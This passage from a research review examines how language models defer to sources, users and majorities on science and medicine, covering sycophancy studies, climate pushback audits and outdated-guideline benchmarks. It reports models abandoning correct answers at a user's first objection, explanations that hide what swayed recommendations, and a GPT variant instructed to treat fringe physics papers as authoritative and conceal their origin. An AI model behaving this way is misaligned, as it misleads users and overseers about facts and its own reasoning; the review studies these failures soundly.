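| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT-OSS, each removal mainly affected the behaviour it targeted. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user pattern did. The two patterns are very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each pattern encodes that somebody has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder encodes who it was. The method gave no clear separation in two other models. In OLMo-2, removing an unrelated pattern worked just as well, and in Gemma-4, nothing Kumar and Chopra tried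 had much effect.

They also ran a more targeted test on the three models in the table, leaving the text unchanged and shifting only the part of the models' activity that distinguishes a source from a user. Making a source look more like a user closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two. This is good evidence that the models represent who made a claim and that this representation affects their answers.

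Removing a pattern of this kind cut Qwen's agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2%, with no clear loss on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. But Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the model could still learn from a correct source. A model that ignored every source would also rarely agree with wrong ones, but it would be useless for looking things up.

### Where the cue takes effect

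Language models process text in layers, and researchers can estimate which answer a model would give if it stopped at each layer. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, did this for three small models on medical exam questions. They took the questions each model had answered correctly and had a physician endorse a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B still got 15% of these questions right, Qwen3-8B 29% and Gemma-2-9B 34%.

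In the early layers the endorsement made no visible difference. The wrong answer then overtook the right one quite suddenly, at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. A first-year student's endorsement had a much weaker effect at the same point and usually didn't change the answer.

Joswin and colleagues argue that the physician's endorsement erases the correct answer from the model. They trained simple classifiers to identify the correct answer from the model's activity on prompts without the endorsement. When the endorsement was added, the classifiers' accuracy on questions where Gemma changed its answer fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

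"Erases" is probably too strong. A classifier that scores far below chance is detecting something systematic, presumably the answer the physician endorsed. The classifiers were trained only on activity without endorsements, so they could easily have missed a correct answer that the model now stored differently. One of the paper's examples also counts against erasure. When Gemma wrote out its reasoning about a man with untreated diabetes, it correctly worked out that his urine would contain little bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, which said bicarbonate would be high. Gemma evidently still had the knowledge and failed to use it.

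The two studies of internal activity also seem to disagree about whether models have a general signal for authority. Joswin and colleagues reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers by copying over the activity that the physician's endorsement caused on that question. When they averaged this activity over many questions, it had almost no effect. Kumar and Chopra got large effects from averages, and a pattern they derived from trivia questions also worked on questions about everyday physics.

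The difference may come from where each team measured. Joswin and colleagues recorded activity just before the model chose a letter, when much of it would push the model towards A, B, C or D. Since the endorsed letter varied between questions, those pushes would tend to cancel in an average. Kumar and Chopra mostly measured at the endorsement. Mammen and colleagues also found that an average could work, without using endorsements. They compared correct answers written in the style of a professor with the same answers in the style of a schoolchild, and subtracting the difference made models less likely to follow a physician who was wrong.

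### Which sources models favour

In all of these experiments, the model had either evidence or knowledge of its own. A model with neither can judge a claim only by its source, so it makes sense to favour the more reliable one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) created this situation in *Whose Facts Win?* by using facts about invented people, places and products. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and attributed each table to a different made-up source.

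The models ranked government agencies highest, followed by newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users, much as a cautious reader might. Academic titles made surprisingly little difference. Schuster and colleagues decline to say which ranking is correct, because that depends on the topic and whether a particular institution deserves trust.

Repetition could reverse the ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, which was clearly wrong because the second copy added no information. When the prompt named two different users above a single table, the models still favoured the government's, although a second person's agreement may be further evidence. The models were therefore more sensitive to how often a claim appeared than to how many people made it. Asking them to ignore simple repetition helped, but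 usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) asked eight commercial and open models to choose between kinds of sources in professional dilemmas. Six ranked governments and regulators first. DeepSeek V3.2 put international bodies such as the WHO slightly ahead, and Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the people directly affected. No model ranked peer-reviewed research first, and all eight ranked anonymous crowdsourcing last.

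Lee also asked about kinds of evidence. Every model ranked public opinion last, and none had expert judgement in its top three. Seven of the eight had both controlled experiments and systematic reviews in their top three, but when comparing sources, they ranked governments above the peer-reviewed research that produces most such evidence. Usually this would do little harm, because agencies base their advice on research. It would matter more when an agency is slow to revise its position, as the WHO was on the airborne spread of COVID-19.

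These rankings need more caution than Schuster and colleagues' results. Each model wrote the dilemmas it then decided, so no two models answered the same questions, and a model may have invented cases that suited its preferences. Lee runs the organisation that owns the benchmark, and the organisation has not released the scenarios. In a separate set of questions about values, each dilemma had two options and five versions, so at least three versions were bound to get the same answer, yet the paper treats this agreement as a sign of stable preferences.

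### Prestige and recommended papers

Recommending papers is a more realistic test of deference, because real papers come with prestigious authors and journals. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 computer science questions and asked them to recommend, for each question, which of ten candidate papers best addressed it. When the researchers swapped the authors, citation counts and publication venues between high- and low-prestige papers but kept the titles and abstracts the same, 39.2% of the recommendations changed.

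The rate ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a pilot study of three small models, the venue had the largest effect and the authors' institutions had almost no effect.

Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with prestige. The models ran at their default settings, which normally include some randomness, and the 39.2% includes changes that would happen if someone asked the same question twice. Tang and Lin measured that kind of change directly by asking models to reconsider.

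Even so, randomness can't explain the whole result, because random changes would not keep moving recommendations away from the same papers. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of recommendations under their real names, but 32.5% after the swap. The drop suggests that prestige data decided at least 20% of the recommendations, and the true figure is probably between that and 39%.

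When Jinadu and colleagues gave middling papers inflated citation counts and elite venues, however, the models chose those papers only slightly more often than chance (27.1% of the time, compared with an expected 25.6%). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance.

Jinadu and colleagues call any such change bias, because they asked for the most relevant paper and didn't mention prestige. That is reasonable for relevance, which can mostly be judged from a title and abstract. But a researcher who asks for the best paper also wants sound methods, which are hard to judge from an abstract. Peer review at a demanding venue is imperfect evidence of sound methods. The study had no human judgements of which paper was best, so it can't show whether prestige made the recommendations better or worse.

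The models' explanations did not reliably show what influenced their recommendations. Telling the models firmly to ignore prestige cut the share of explanations that mentioned it from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%.

### A planted expert is not a consensus

Most of these experiments test whether a model will abandon a consensus when an expert contradicts it, so they don't show that models overrate scientific consensus. The right answer to a medical exam question is normally the one that the profession accepts. A physician in the prompt who endorses a different answer is a lone dissenter who offers no evidence, and a model that adopts that answer is deferring to an authority against the consensus.

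So a model could do well on these tests for a bad reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never adopted the answer attributed to the "verified source", perhaps because it weighs sources sensibly, or perhaps because hardly anything in a prompt can override what it learned in training. Trivia questions can't distinguish these explanations, because what it learned was correct.

Experimenters also can't easily change the attribution of a consensus claim that a model learned in training. The claim appears in thousands of documents, often stated as fact without mentioning experts, and mixed in with the evidence for it. To remove the experts' endorsement but keep the evidence, experimenters would have to retrain the model on edited text. Frequency might matter more than authority in training too, given Schuster and colleagues' results on repetition, but those results concern two copies of a table in a prompt,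 which is very different from a claim repeated across thousands of training documents.

Prompts could come closer to testing deference to scientific consensus. An experimenter could tell the model that nearly all cardiologists accept a claim, or that they split 60 to 40, and vary the evidence independently. The experimenter could also make the expert right at a known rate and compare the model's deference with the amount Bayes' rule prescribes. In current experiments, a model that had learned the acid theory of ulcers from 1983 textbooks would disagree with a physician in the prompt who blamed bacteria, and a test scored against those textbooks would mark the model correct.

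## How models answer on settled science, and what happens when users object

Models usually answer questions about well-established science correctly at first, but they often abandon the answer as soon as the user disagrees. Some people who ask a chatbot about climate change or vaccines argue with its reply, but few tell it which answer an expert endorsed, as the experimenters did.

### Ordinary answers

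People on the social network X often ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to settle scientific arguments. In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Hausfather (2025) noticed that many don't get the answer they hoped for. xAI has tried to make Grok fit its developers' politics, but Grok still mostly gives mainstream answers on climate change, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified organisms.

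Hausfather uses "consensus" for the range of answers that a model has learned to treat as likely, and points out that no experts voted on it. On climate change, these answers match the scientific consensus, but a model could learn a popular error in the same way.

Grok's record is also less consistent than Hausfather suggests. In May 2025 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked it whether climate change is an urgent threat. According to E&E News' *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Grok Is Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, Grok presented findings from US government scientists alongside claims from people who play down the risks, while ChatGPT and Gemini simply stated the consensus. How urgent a threat is depends partly on values, so some qualification would have been fair. But Grok also told a reporter that neither "we're all gonna die" nor "it's all a hoax" holds up, which is true but makes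 the scientific position sound like a compromise between two camps.

Later that year the campaign group Global Witness posed as users with different beliefs. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports that Grok gave climate denial and conspiracy theories to a user who seemed hostile to science. ChatGPT recommended climate sceptics with a warning, according to Common Dreams (2025), and Meta AI made similar recommendations to both kinds of user. Hausfather's observation therefore probably holds for ordinary questions, but less well for Grok when a user's messages suggest which answer they want.

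An audit in the medical journal *BMJ Open* (April 2026) was more critical, finding problems such as errors and false balance in half the answers from five chatbots. But the audit tested the chatbots in February 2025, so the figure may not apply to current models.

In November 2026, University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, released a larger audit of 33 models, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* The table combines figures from Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) and a Russian news article, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* ("AI loses up to 35% of its accuracy if the user argues about the climate").

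| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Textbook-style climate questions (best models) | 88–96% |
| How confident experts are in a given finding (flagship models) | about 78% |
| Whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim (best models) | 71–77% |
| Whether a single policy would increase or reduce warming | 72–89% |
| Whether two policies together do more, less or the same as separately | 33.8% |

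The result on expert confidence matters most for deference. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, states its confidence in many of its findings. Models were better at answering textbook questions than at judging how sure the experts were, and the smallest open models got only 47% of the confidence questions right. A model like that can describe the science correctly and still mislead people about how settled it is.

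The models' difficulty with evidence suggests the same conclusion. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that climate scientists judged some of the models' long explanations comparable to PhD-level work, but even the best models often misjudged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The 33.8% score on pairs of policies is harder to interpret. It is no better than guessing among three possible answers, but the researchers took the right answers from a climate simulator, which might not predict the effects of real policies exactly.

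Accuracy also depended on the language of the question, averaging 88.6% in English, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The evidence for global warming is the same in every language, so these differences must come from the models, probably from how much text they were trained on in each language.

### When the user disagrees

In a separate experiment, the UNESCO team had 15 models assess common climate misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. When a model answered correctly, the researchers objected, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by making up evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that about eight in ten concessions came at the first sign of disagreement.

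Every model gave way on some answers, but none gave way on all of them, so some of the coverage, such as IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, makes this sound worse than it was. If the models started at about 90%, their accuracy on straightforward questions, they were still right 55% to 59% of the time at the end. Even so, they would have given up a lot of well-established science because somebody said "I don't think that's right": between 34% and 39% of their correct answers, including about three in ten at the first objection.

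News accounts seem to disagree about whether the user's credentials mattered. Global Issues lists claimed expertise among the ways the researchers pressured the models. The Russian article reports that users who introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or climate sceptics got equally accurate answers until they began to object. Global Issues is probably describing users who claimed expertise during the argument, and the Russian article users who stated their identity before the first answer. Either way, credentials can't explain most of the concessions, because most came after simple disagreement.

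Bayes' rule can't justify these reversals either. Suppose a model is 99% sure that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change, and that users are twice as likely to object to a false statement as to a true one. An objection should then halve the odds from 99:1 to about 50:1, which is still a probability of 98%. Objections should probably matter even less on climate change, since people who reject the science will often object to true statements.

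Concessions to made-up evidence are harder to judge, because a model that can't look up a study has some reason to take a user's description of it seriously. But the made-up evidence came at the end of the argument, so it can explain only a minority of the concessions.

By Tang and Lin's rule, changing answers so readily would make a model less accurate even if users were sometimes right. If users objected to every answer, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose at least three times as many correct answers as it could gain.

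### When scepticism makes a model firmer

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, expected sceptical users to push models towards false balance but found almost the opposite. The study tested three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) on questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. Some questions asked about an established fact, such as whether humans have caused most of the warming since 1950. In others, the user stated a common myth as their own opinion. Cheon kept the question the same and varied whether the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

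Cheon then counted how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus. On climate change, the rate in Llama's answers roughly tripled, from 0.066 for neutral users to 0.185 for strong sceptics. It rose by 0.054 in Qwen's answers, which also took a softer tone, and hardly changed in Mistral's. Concerned users had almost no effect on any model, so Llama and Qwen seem to have been reacting to scepticism in particular. Llama didn't hedge more or use more phrases that signal false balance.

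The threefold increase probably overstates how much firmer Llama became, because a model can mention the consensus more often without changing its position. An independent judge comparing pairs of answers rated the one written for the strong sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Scores on a coarser scale from 0 to 3 barely changed.

These results conflict with UNESCO's less than they first appear to, because users in Cheon's main experiment expressed their doubts along with the question, whereas UNESCO's users objected to an answer the model had already given. UNESCO's models also held steady when a user only said they were a climate sceptic. A doubt stated in advance may indicate which point the model needs to defend, while an objection suggests that its last answer was unsatisfactory.

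The models Cheon tested also became less steady in longer conversations. As the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama's statements of fact weakened but its rebuttals of myths became firmer, so its average score fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54 out of 3. Qwen's answers weakened overall. Mistral, which had seemed indifferent to scepticism, began to assert the consensus more strongly. Cheon used a modest number of questions for this test, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

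### Whether the model noticed the scepticism

To find out why the models reacted differently, Cheon trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the type of prompt from a model's internal activity. The best probes distinguished a strongly sceptical user from a neutral one every time in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral (chance is 50%). Cheon concludes that Mistral held its position in single answers because it largely did not detect the user's scepticism.

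That would be the right result for a bad reason, but the probes are weak evidence for it. Their margins of error imply about 50 examples per model, and a classifier trained on so few can easily miss information. Mistral's later reaction also shows that it could detect scepticism. It is possible, as Cheon suggests, that the scepticism first had to build up past a threshold.

Cheon also tested whether the activity the probes had found in Llama causes its firmer answers. Replacing Llama's activity on sceptical prompts with its activity on neutral ones restored the neutral behaviour in half of the cases, and in 83% of those where the answers had originally differed. This is consistent with the activity having a causal role, but the result was not statistically significant.

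Llama's firmness on the climate did not fully carry over to vaccines. When a strong sceptic stated a climate myth, the rate of consensus phrases in Llama's reply rose by 0.133, but for vaccine myths it fell by 0.050. A developer who tested only climate questions would have missed this fall. Cheon considers it the study's most consequential result, since bad advice about vaccines can do immediate harm. The fall was small, however, and doesn't mean that Llama endorsed the myths. Nor do vaccines weaken every model's replies, since Qwen's statements of fact became firmer by about as much for vaccines as for the climate.

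### Following arguments or following the majority

A model may change its answer after receiving other views because of the arguments or just because of how many others disagree. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) was designed to separate these two causes. Each of 35 models analysed a case alone, reviewed its own answer, and then received the views of eight anonymous AI analysts and a summary of the majority position. The private review plays the same role as Tang and Lin's request to reconsider.

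In a follow-up with 11 of the models, Abtahi and colleagues reversed the summary in 30 cases with known answers but left the analysts' arguments unchanged. This should make little difference to a model that relies on the arguments. In another 50 cases, they showed the models only two weak analysts. The table gives the change in each model's score for how well it revised its beliefs, in points out of 100.

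| Model | Majority summary reversed | Only two weak analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.2 | −2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −1.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +4.3 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +11.6 | +5.8 |

Abtahi and colleagues call Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Nano argument-evaluators. The reversed summary didn't affect these three models, which would also be true if they had ignored the analysts altogether. But they did slightly worse when they had only two weak analysts to learn from, so they were probably using the arguments.

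Mistral Small and Qwen3-8B followed the majority, yet a false summary improved their scores. Abtahi and colleagues think the conflict between the summary and the arguments forced the models to reason for themselves. A simpler explanation is that the analysts had been wrong about the main claims in these cases, so reversing the summary made it right about those claims. Under both explanations, the models were reacting to the summary.

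Following a majority can be reasonable, but this majority consisted of mid-sized AI models, whose errors are probably highly correlated. A model that can read the arguments also has less need to rely on how many others agree. In ordinary runs, reversing the summary generally had the least effect on the models that cited particular arguments, so their explanations were informative here.

The follow-up is small, and Abtahi and colleagues chose the 11 models for variety, so it can't show how common each habit is. Also, most of the main benchmark consists of ambiguous problems in medicine, software and statistics. A model that follows a majority of AI analysts on those problems might treat a consensus of climate scientists differently.

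### What fringe papers can do

Documents can change a model's answers much more than a user's objections can, at least when the model is told to believe them. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two customised versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-5.1. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online repository of alternative physics. One set covered gravitational waves and the other covered the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They told both versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

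Physicists gave the ordinary version of GPT-5.1 scores of 6 to 10 out of 10 on almost a dozen questions, and the customised versions 0 to 2. The fringe version answered yes when asked whether the fine-structure constant can be derived from the best way of packing objects together, though physicists know of no such connection.

This mostly tested whether the model would follow instructions. Collins and colleagues had told it which papers to trust, so the low marks don't show that fringe papers alone would change its answers. Testing that would have required giving the model the papers without the instructions. The result is more useful as a warning about how easily someone could mislead the public. Choosing each set of papers took about ten hours, nobody had to retrain the model, and a new user couldn't see the instructions. The team members who weren't physicists couldn't spot the wrong answers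 without help.

An informal test in the same paper may reveal more about models' own judgement. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up an invented detection of a black hole merging with a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 Suns, but only one or two of the models identified the error. The others may well have been able to state the limit, which is standard astrophysics, but failed to apply it when the request presented the detection as real.

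### How a model can be both deferential and easily moved

A model that repeats the textbook may still give in to a user who contradicts it. How confident the model is at first and how much weight it gives to an objection are separate matters, and it can get both wrong.

Suppose the evidence justifies 95% confidence in a claim, but nearly every textbook states it as fact, and a model gives it a probability of 99.9%. A user then says, "I don't think that's right," and the model drops to 40%. Its odds have fallen from 999:1 to 2:3. To justify that change, the objection would have to be about 1,500 times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true, and no objection given without reasons could be. The model was too confident before the objection and not confident enough after it, although the user had given it no new information about the evidence.

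Both errors could come from the same habit of reflecting what people say instead of weighing the evidence. The first answer reflects how people usually write about the subject, and the second reflects what the user has just said. Preference training probably strengthens the second effect, since raters tend to like agreement. A model that weighed the evidence would have been less confident at first and would hardly have changed its answer when the user objected.

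### Why holding firm isn't enough

The UNESCO team challenged models only on their correct answers, so a model that never changed an answer would have scored perfectly. Cheon's questions have the same limitation, because the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccines and evolution is correct, and asserting it more strongly always looks like an improvement. The table shows why such tests can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness or simple deference.

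| What the model does | Consensus is right, user offers no evidence | Consensus is wrong, user offers strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | Right | Wrong |
| Always agrees with the user | Wrong | Right |
| Always follows the experts | Right | Wrong until the experts change their minds |
| Weighs the evidence | Right | Usually right |

A model that always follows the experts will seldom do harm, because the experts are right on most questions people ask. But if, in March 2020, researchers had run a test like UNESCO's with official statements as the answer key, a model could have passed by repeating that COVID-19 was not airborne in every round of the argument.

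## Tests on medical findings that were later revised

Researchers can use revised medical findings to test whether a model holds on to a mistaken consensus, which they can't do with questions about climate change or vaccines. Guideline committees and review groups publish dated versions of their conclusions, so researchers can find questions on which the expert answer changed and check which version a model gives.

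### One recommendation, three tests

Drugs and radiation given before surgery for rectal cancer sometimes shrink the tumour until doctors can find no trace of it. They can then operate anyway, or monitor the patient closely and operate only if the cancer returns, which is called watch-and-wait. In 2021, Spanish cancer specialists would not formally recommend watch-and-wait and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. In their 2025 guideline, they concluded that it works about as well as surgery and that doctors should present it as an option.

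Researchers have built three kinds of test from changes like this one. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) asked undated questions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called TempoMed-Bench, in which each question names a guideline and its year. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used one called ChronoEvo, which supplies the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline and asks for an updated recommendation. The watch-and-wait example comes from Guan and colleagues' collection, and the table adapts it to all three designs.

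| Test | What the model sees | Old answer | New answer | Possible failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladika and colleagues | "After a complete response, is watch-and-wait as good as surgery?" | Not enough information | Supported | Gives the old verdict, or says "refuted", which was never the verdict |
| Guan and colleagues | A patient's case, and the name and year of the guideline | Only in trials or for selected patients (correct for 2021) | Offer it as an option (correct for 2025) | Gives the same answer for both years |
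| Zeng and colleagues | The 2021 recommendation and evidence from the 2025 guideline | Only in trials or for selected patients | Offer it as an option after a well-documented complete response | Keeps the old restriction, leaves out the need for a documented response, or tells everyone to avoid surgery |

An undated question shows which view a model gives by default. Adding a year to the question shows whether the model can match each view to the period when it was current, and supplying the new guidance shows whether it can revise its advice.

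### Answers to undated questions

Vladika and colleagues used systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. GPT-4o mini turned each review's aim into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them. Two annotators checked all 512.

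Eight models then answered these questions from memory. Vladika and colleagues scored the answers against both the old and the new verdicts, using F1, a measure of accuracy that here gives each verdict equal weight. Six of the eight scored better against the old verdicts, including GPT-4o by 3.0 points out of 100 and Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8. The other two, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, scored better against the new verdicts, by 7.4 and 2.9 points.

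These scores are weak evidence that models prefer older medical findings. All of them fell between 26 and 37, and random guessing would score about 33. A model that often answers "not enough information" could also appear to favor the old verdicts, because that was the old verdict on 237 questions and the new one on only 160. A model that always gave this answer would score about 5 points higher against the old verdicts than against the new ones.

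The counts also imply that only 115 of the 512 changes were reversals between "supported" and "refuted". In 237 cases, a later review reached a verdict where the earlier one had found too little evidence, so there was no earlier conclusion for a model to repeat. In the other 160, Cochrane withdrew its earlier verdict.

The models' explanations are more convincing. When asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, Mistral 24B said yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review had strongly supported a change in practice, but the 2023 update called for more large trials. Vladika and colleagues inspected many of the wrong answers and found that outdated references like this were the most common explanation.

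### Answers for a particular year

Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that a medical organisation had revised. The options were the new recommendation, the old one, two that were never right, and "I do not know". When the question named the newer guideline, GPT-5 chose the new recommendation 71% of the time and the old one 15%. The researchers then changed only the year, which made the old recommendation correct. The models were 25% to 54% as accurate on these historical questions as on the current ones.

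This seems to contradict *Facts Fade Fast*, where most models did slightly better on older answers. But a model can score low on historical questions and still remember the old recommendation. If it ignored the year and always picked the new recommendation, it would score 100% on the current questions and 0% on the historical ones, however well it remembered both. A model can learn a recommendation from 2014 without learning its date. It may then repeat the recommendation as current advice but fail to give it when asked what doctors recommended in 2014.

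Both tests also found that models know recent medicine less well. In Vladika and colleagues' full set of 16,501 questions, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on current guidance fell steadily the more recent the guideline was, rather than dropping suddenly at the date when a model's training text ended.

The multiple-choice format probably helped models pick the new recommendations. In one published example, about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the new recommendation is the longest and most detailed option, so a model might pick it without knowing the guideline. Vladika and colleagues' questions contained no such hint.

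Guan and colleagues also asked models, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with an old recommendation and a new one. GPT-5 switched from the old one to the new one at the right time in under 4% of cases. This test was very demanding, since establishing one switch took 54 answers. Models also had to agree with the old recommendation in every year before the change, even though the issuing organisation might not have published any guideline by 2000.

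### Answers with the new guidance supplied

Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,709 revised recommendations and graded each answer on whether it recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the new recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised 98.0% of the changes and was clinically correct in 91.6% of cases, but it fully incorporated only 77.9% of the changes. The gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it was 20.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.3 points for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

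Qwen3-4B did not fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions, but it kept outdated advice in only 5.9% of its answers, so repeating old advice does not explain most of this gap. Nearly a third of the revisions added a recommendation where there had been none. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, but the grading required every important detail, and longer recommendations were harder to incorporate fully.

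Missing details can still be dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete, including 61 that were clinically wrong. If an answer said "offer watch-and-wait" without requiring a documented complete response, a doctor might offer it to a patient who still had a tumour.

Outdated advice persisted most often when a revision changed how strongly experts recommended something (10.7%) or widened the group of patients it applied to (10.6%). The rate was 3.0% for newly added recommendations. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence, outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, but the share that fully incorporated the new evidence hardly changed (58.5% to 59.3%). The small improvement suggests that the model's errors were not mainly due to giving the new evidence too little priority.

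GPT-5 extracted the revisions, checked them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could have affected the results. But a second model and the two clinicians also found a large gap. ChronoEvo is not fully independent of TempoMed-Bench, because Zeng and colleagues started from the guidelines that Guan and colleagues had collected.

### Why a model gives an outdated answer

One explanation is that the old view takes up more of the training text. Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training text, which its developers had published, for the titles of the Cochrane reviews. Older reviews appeared more often, presumably because people had had longer to cite and discuss them. Yet OLMo 2 was one of the two models that did better on the new verdicts, so frequency can't be the only factor.

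*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) provides better support. It tested 12 models on 87 reversals in medicine. All the models answered nearly every question about long-settled reversals correctly. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, 76% for GPT-4o and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. This drop is consistent with corrections taking time to spread through the text that models learn from, although the recent questions may also have been harder.

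A second explanation is that models give new evidence too little weight, but when Ahmed and colleagues gave four open models a document with the current recommendation, the models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. They may already have known many of these answers, but they also gave a lot of weight to outdated documents. An outdated document overturned 30% of one Llama model's correct answers and 37% of one Qwen model's without an instruction to trust it, and 66% and 75% with one. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) likewise warns that models can err either by keeping outdated knowledge or by deferring too much to flawed documents.

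A model can follow a document without judging how good its evidence is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale, and their grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity did better, though mostly by picking up on wording. However, nobody could reliably work out most of the correct grades from the one-sentence claims. About 96% of the claims were findings from single trials, and their correct grades depended on how an automated rating of the trial's quality compared with other trials' ratings.

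The third explanation is that models can't tell when what they know applied. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 revised recommendations. They showed four open models the old document for each one twice, changing only the supposed date of the question. On one date the recommendation still applied, and on the other a newer one had replaced it. Changing the date made little difference. But when the prompt also stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47.

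The larger models can therefore compare dates, but they seem to lack information about when a recommendation expired. A document's age is a poor guide to that because most strong recommendations survive a revision, as the American heart guidelines showed. A model that rejected every old document would usually be wrong. Looking up the guidelines helps only partly. Search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on Guan and colleagues' historical questions from 38% to between 44% and 52%, depending on the tool. In one failure, GPT-5 retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that may have conflicted with it.

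When a model answers from memory, the main problem seems to be that a recent correction has had little time to spread, but when it answers from a document, the problem is probably more often that it fails to identify whether the document still applies.

### When the answer key is out of date

A test's answer key can also become outdated. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, checked an older benchmark against the latest guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. The answers still matched for 92.2% of the questions about liver cancer but only 43.8% of those about the most common type of lung cancer.

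Huang and colleagues then retrained Qwen3-4B on current guidelines. The best version improved from 63.1% to 82.1% on the liver questions but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the lung questions. The researchers attribute the fall to the test's outdated answers, which cause current answers to be marked wrong. This can be only part of the reason, because a model that always gave the current answer would still score about 44%. The retrained model must therefore have got at least a fifth of the lung questions wrong under both the old and the new guidelines.

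Huang and colleagues also describe a case in which the right answer stays the same after a guideline is revised. A man treated for liver cancer two years ago has a clear ultrasound and a normal blood test. The latest guideline changes who counts as high risk, but his next step is still to repeat the ultrasound and blood test in six months. If a test included only cases where the answer changed, a model would score well by assuming that every revision changes the advice.

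### Agreeing with the newer officials

A model could pass all these tests by repeating whatever the relevant officials said most recently. If it recommends offering watch-and-wait, it may have weighed the studies of patients who avoided surgery, or it may just have learned the 2025 guideline. A model that weighs evidence and one that repeats guidelines would give different answers only after the evidence had become convincing and before the committee changed its advice.

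Some revisions don't correct a factual mistake. The 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity defined adult obesity as a body mass index (BMI) of 25 or more. The society's 2024 guideline also requires a measurement such as waist size to confirm excess fat. One of Guan and colleagues' questions describes a woman with a BMI of 24.2, a large waist and diabetes. The correct answer is that she is obese under the 2024 guideline but not the 2022 one. No study could show which definition is true, so a model can get both answers right only with information about what the society decided and when.

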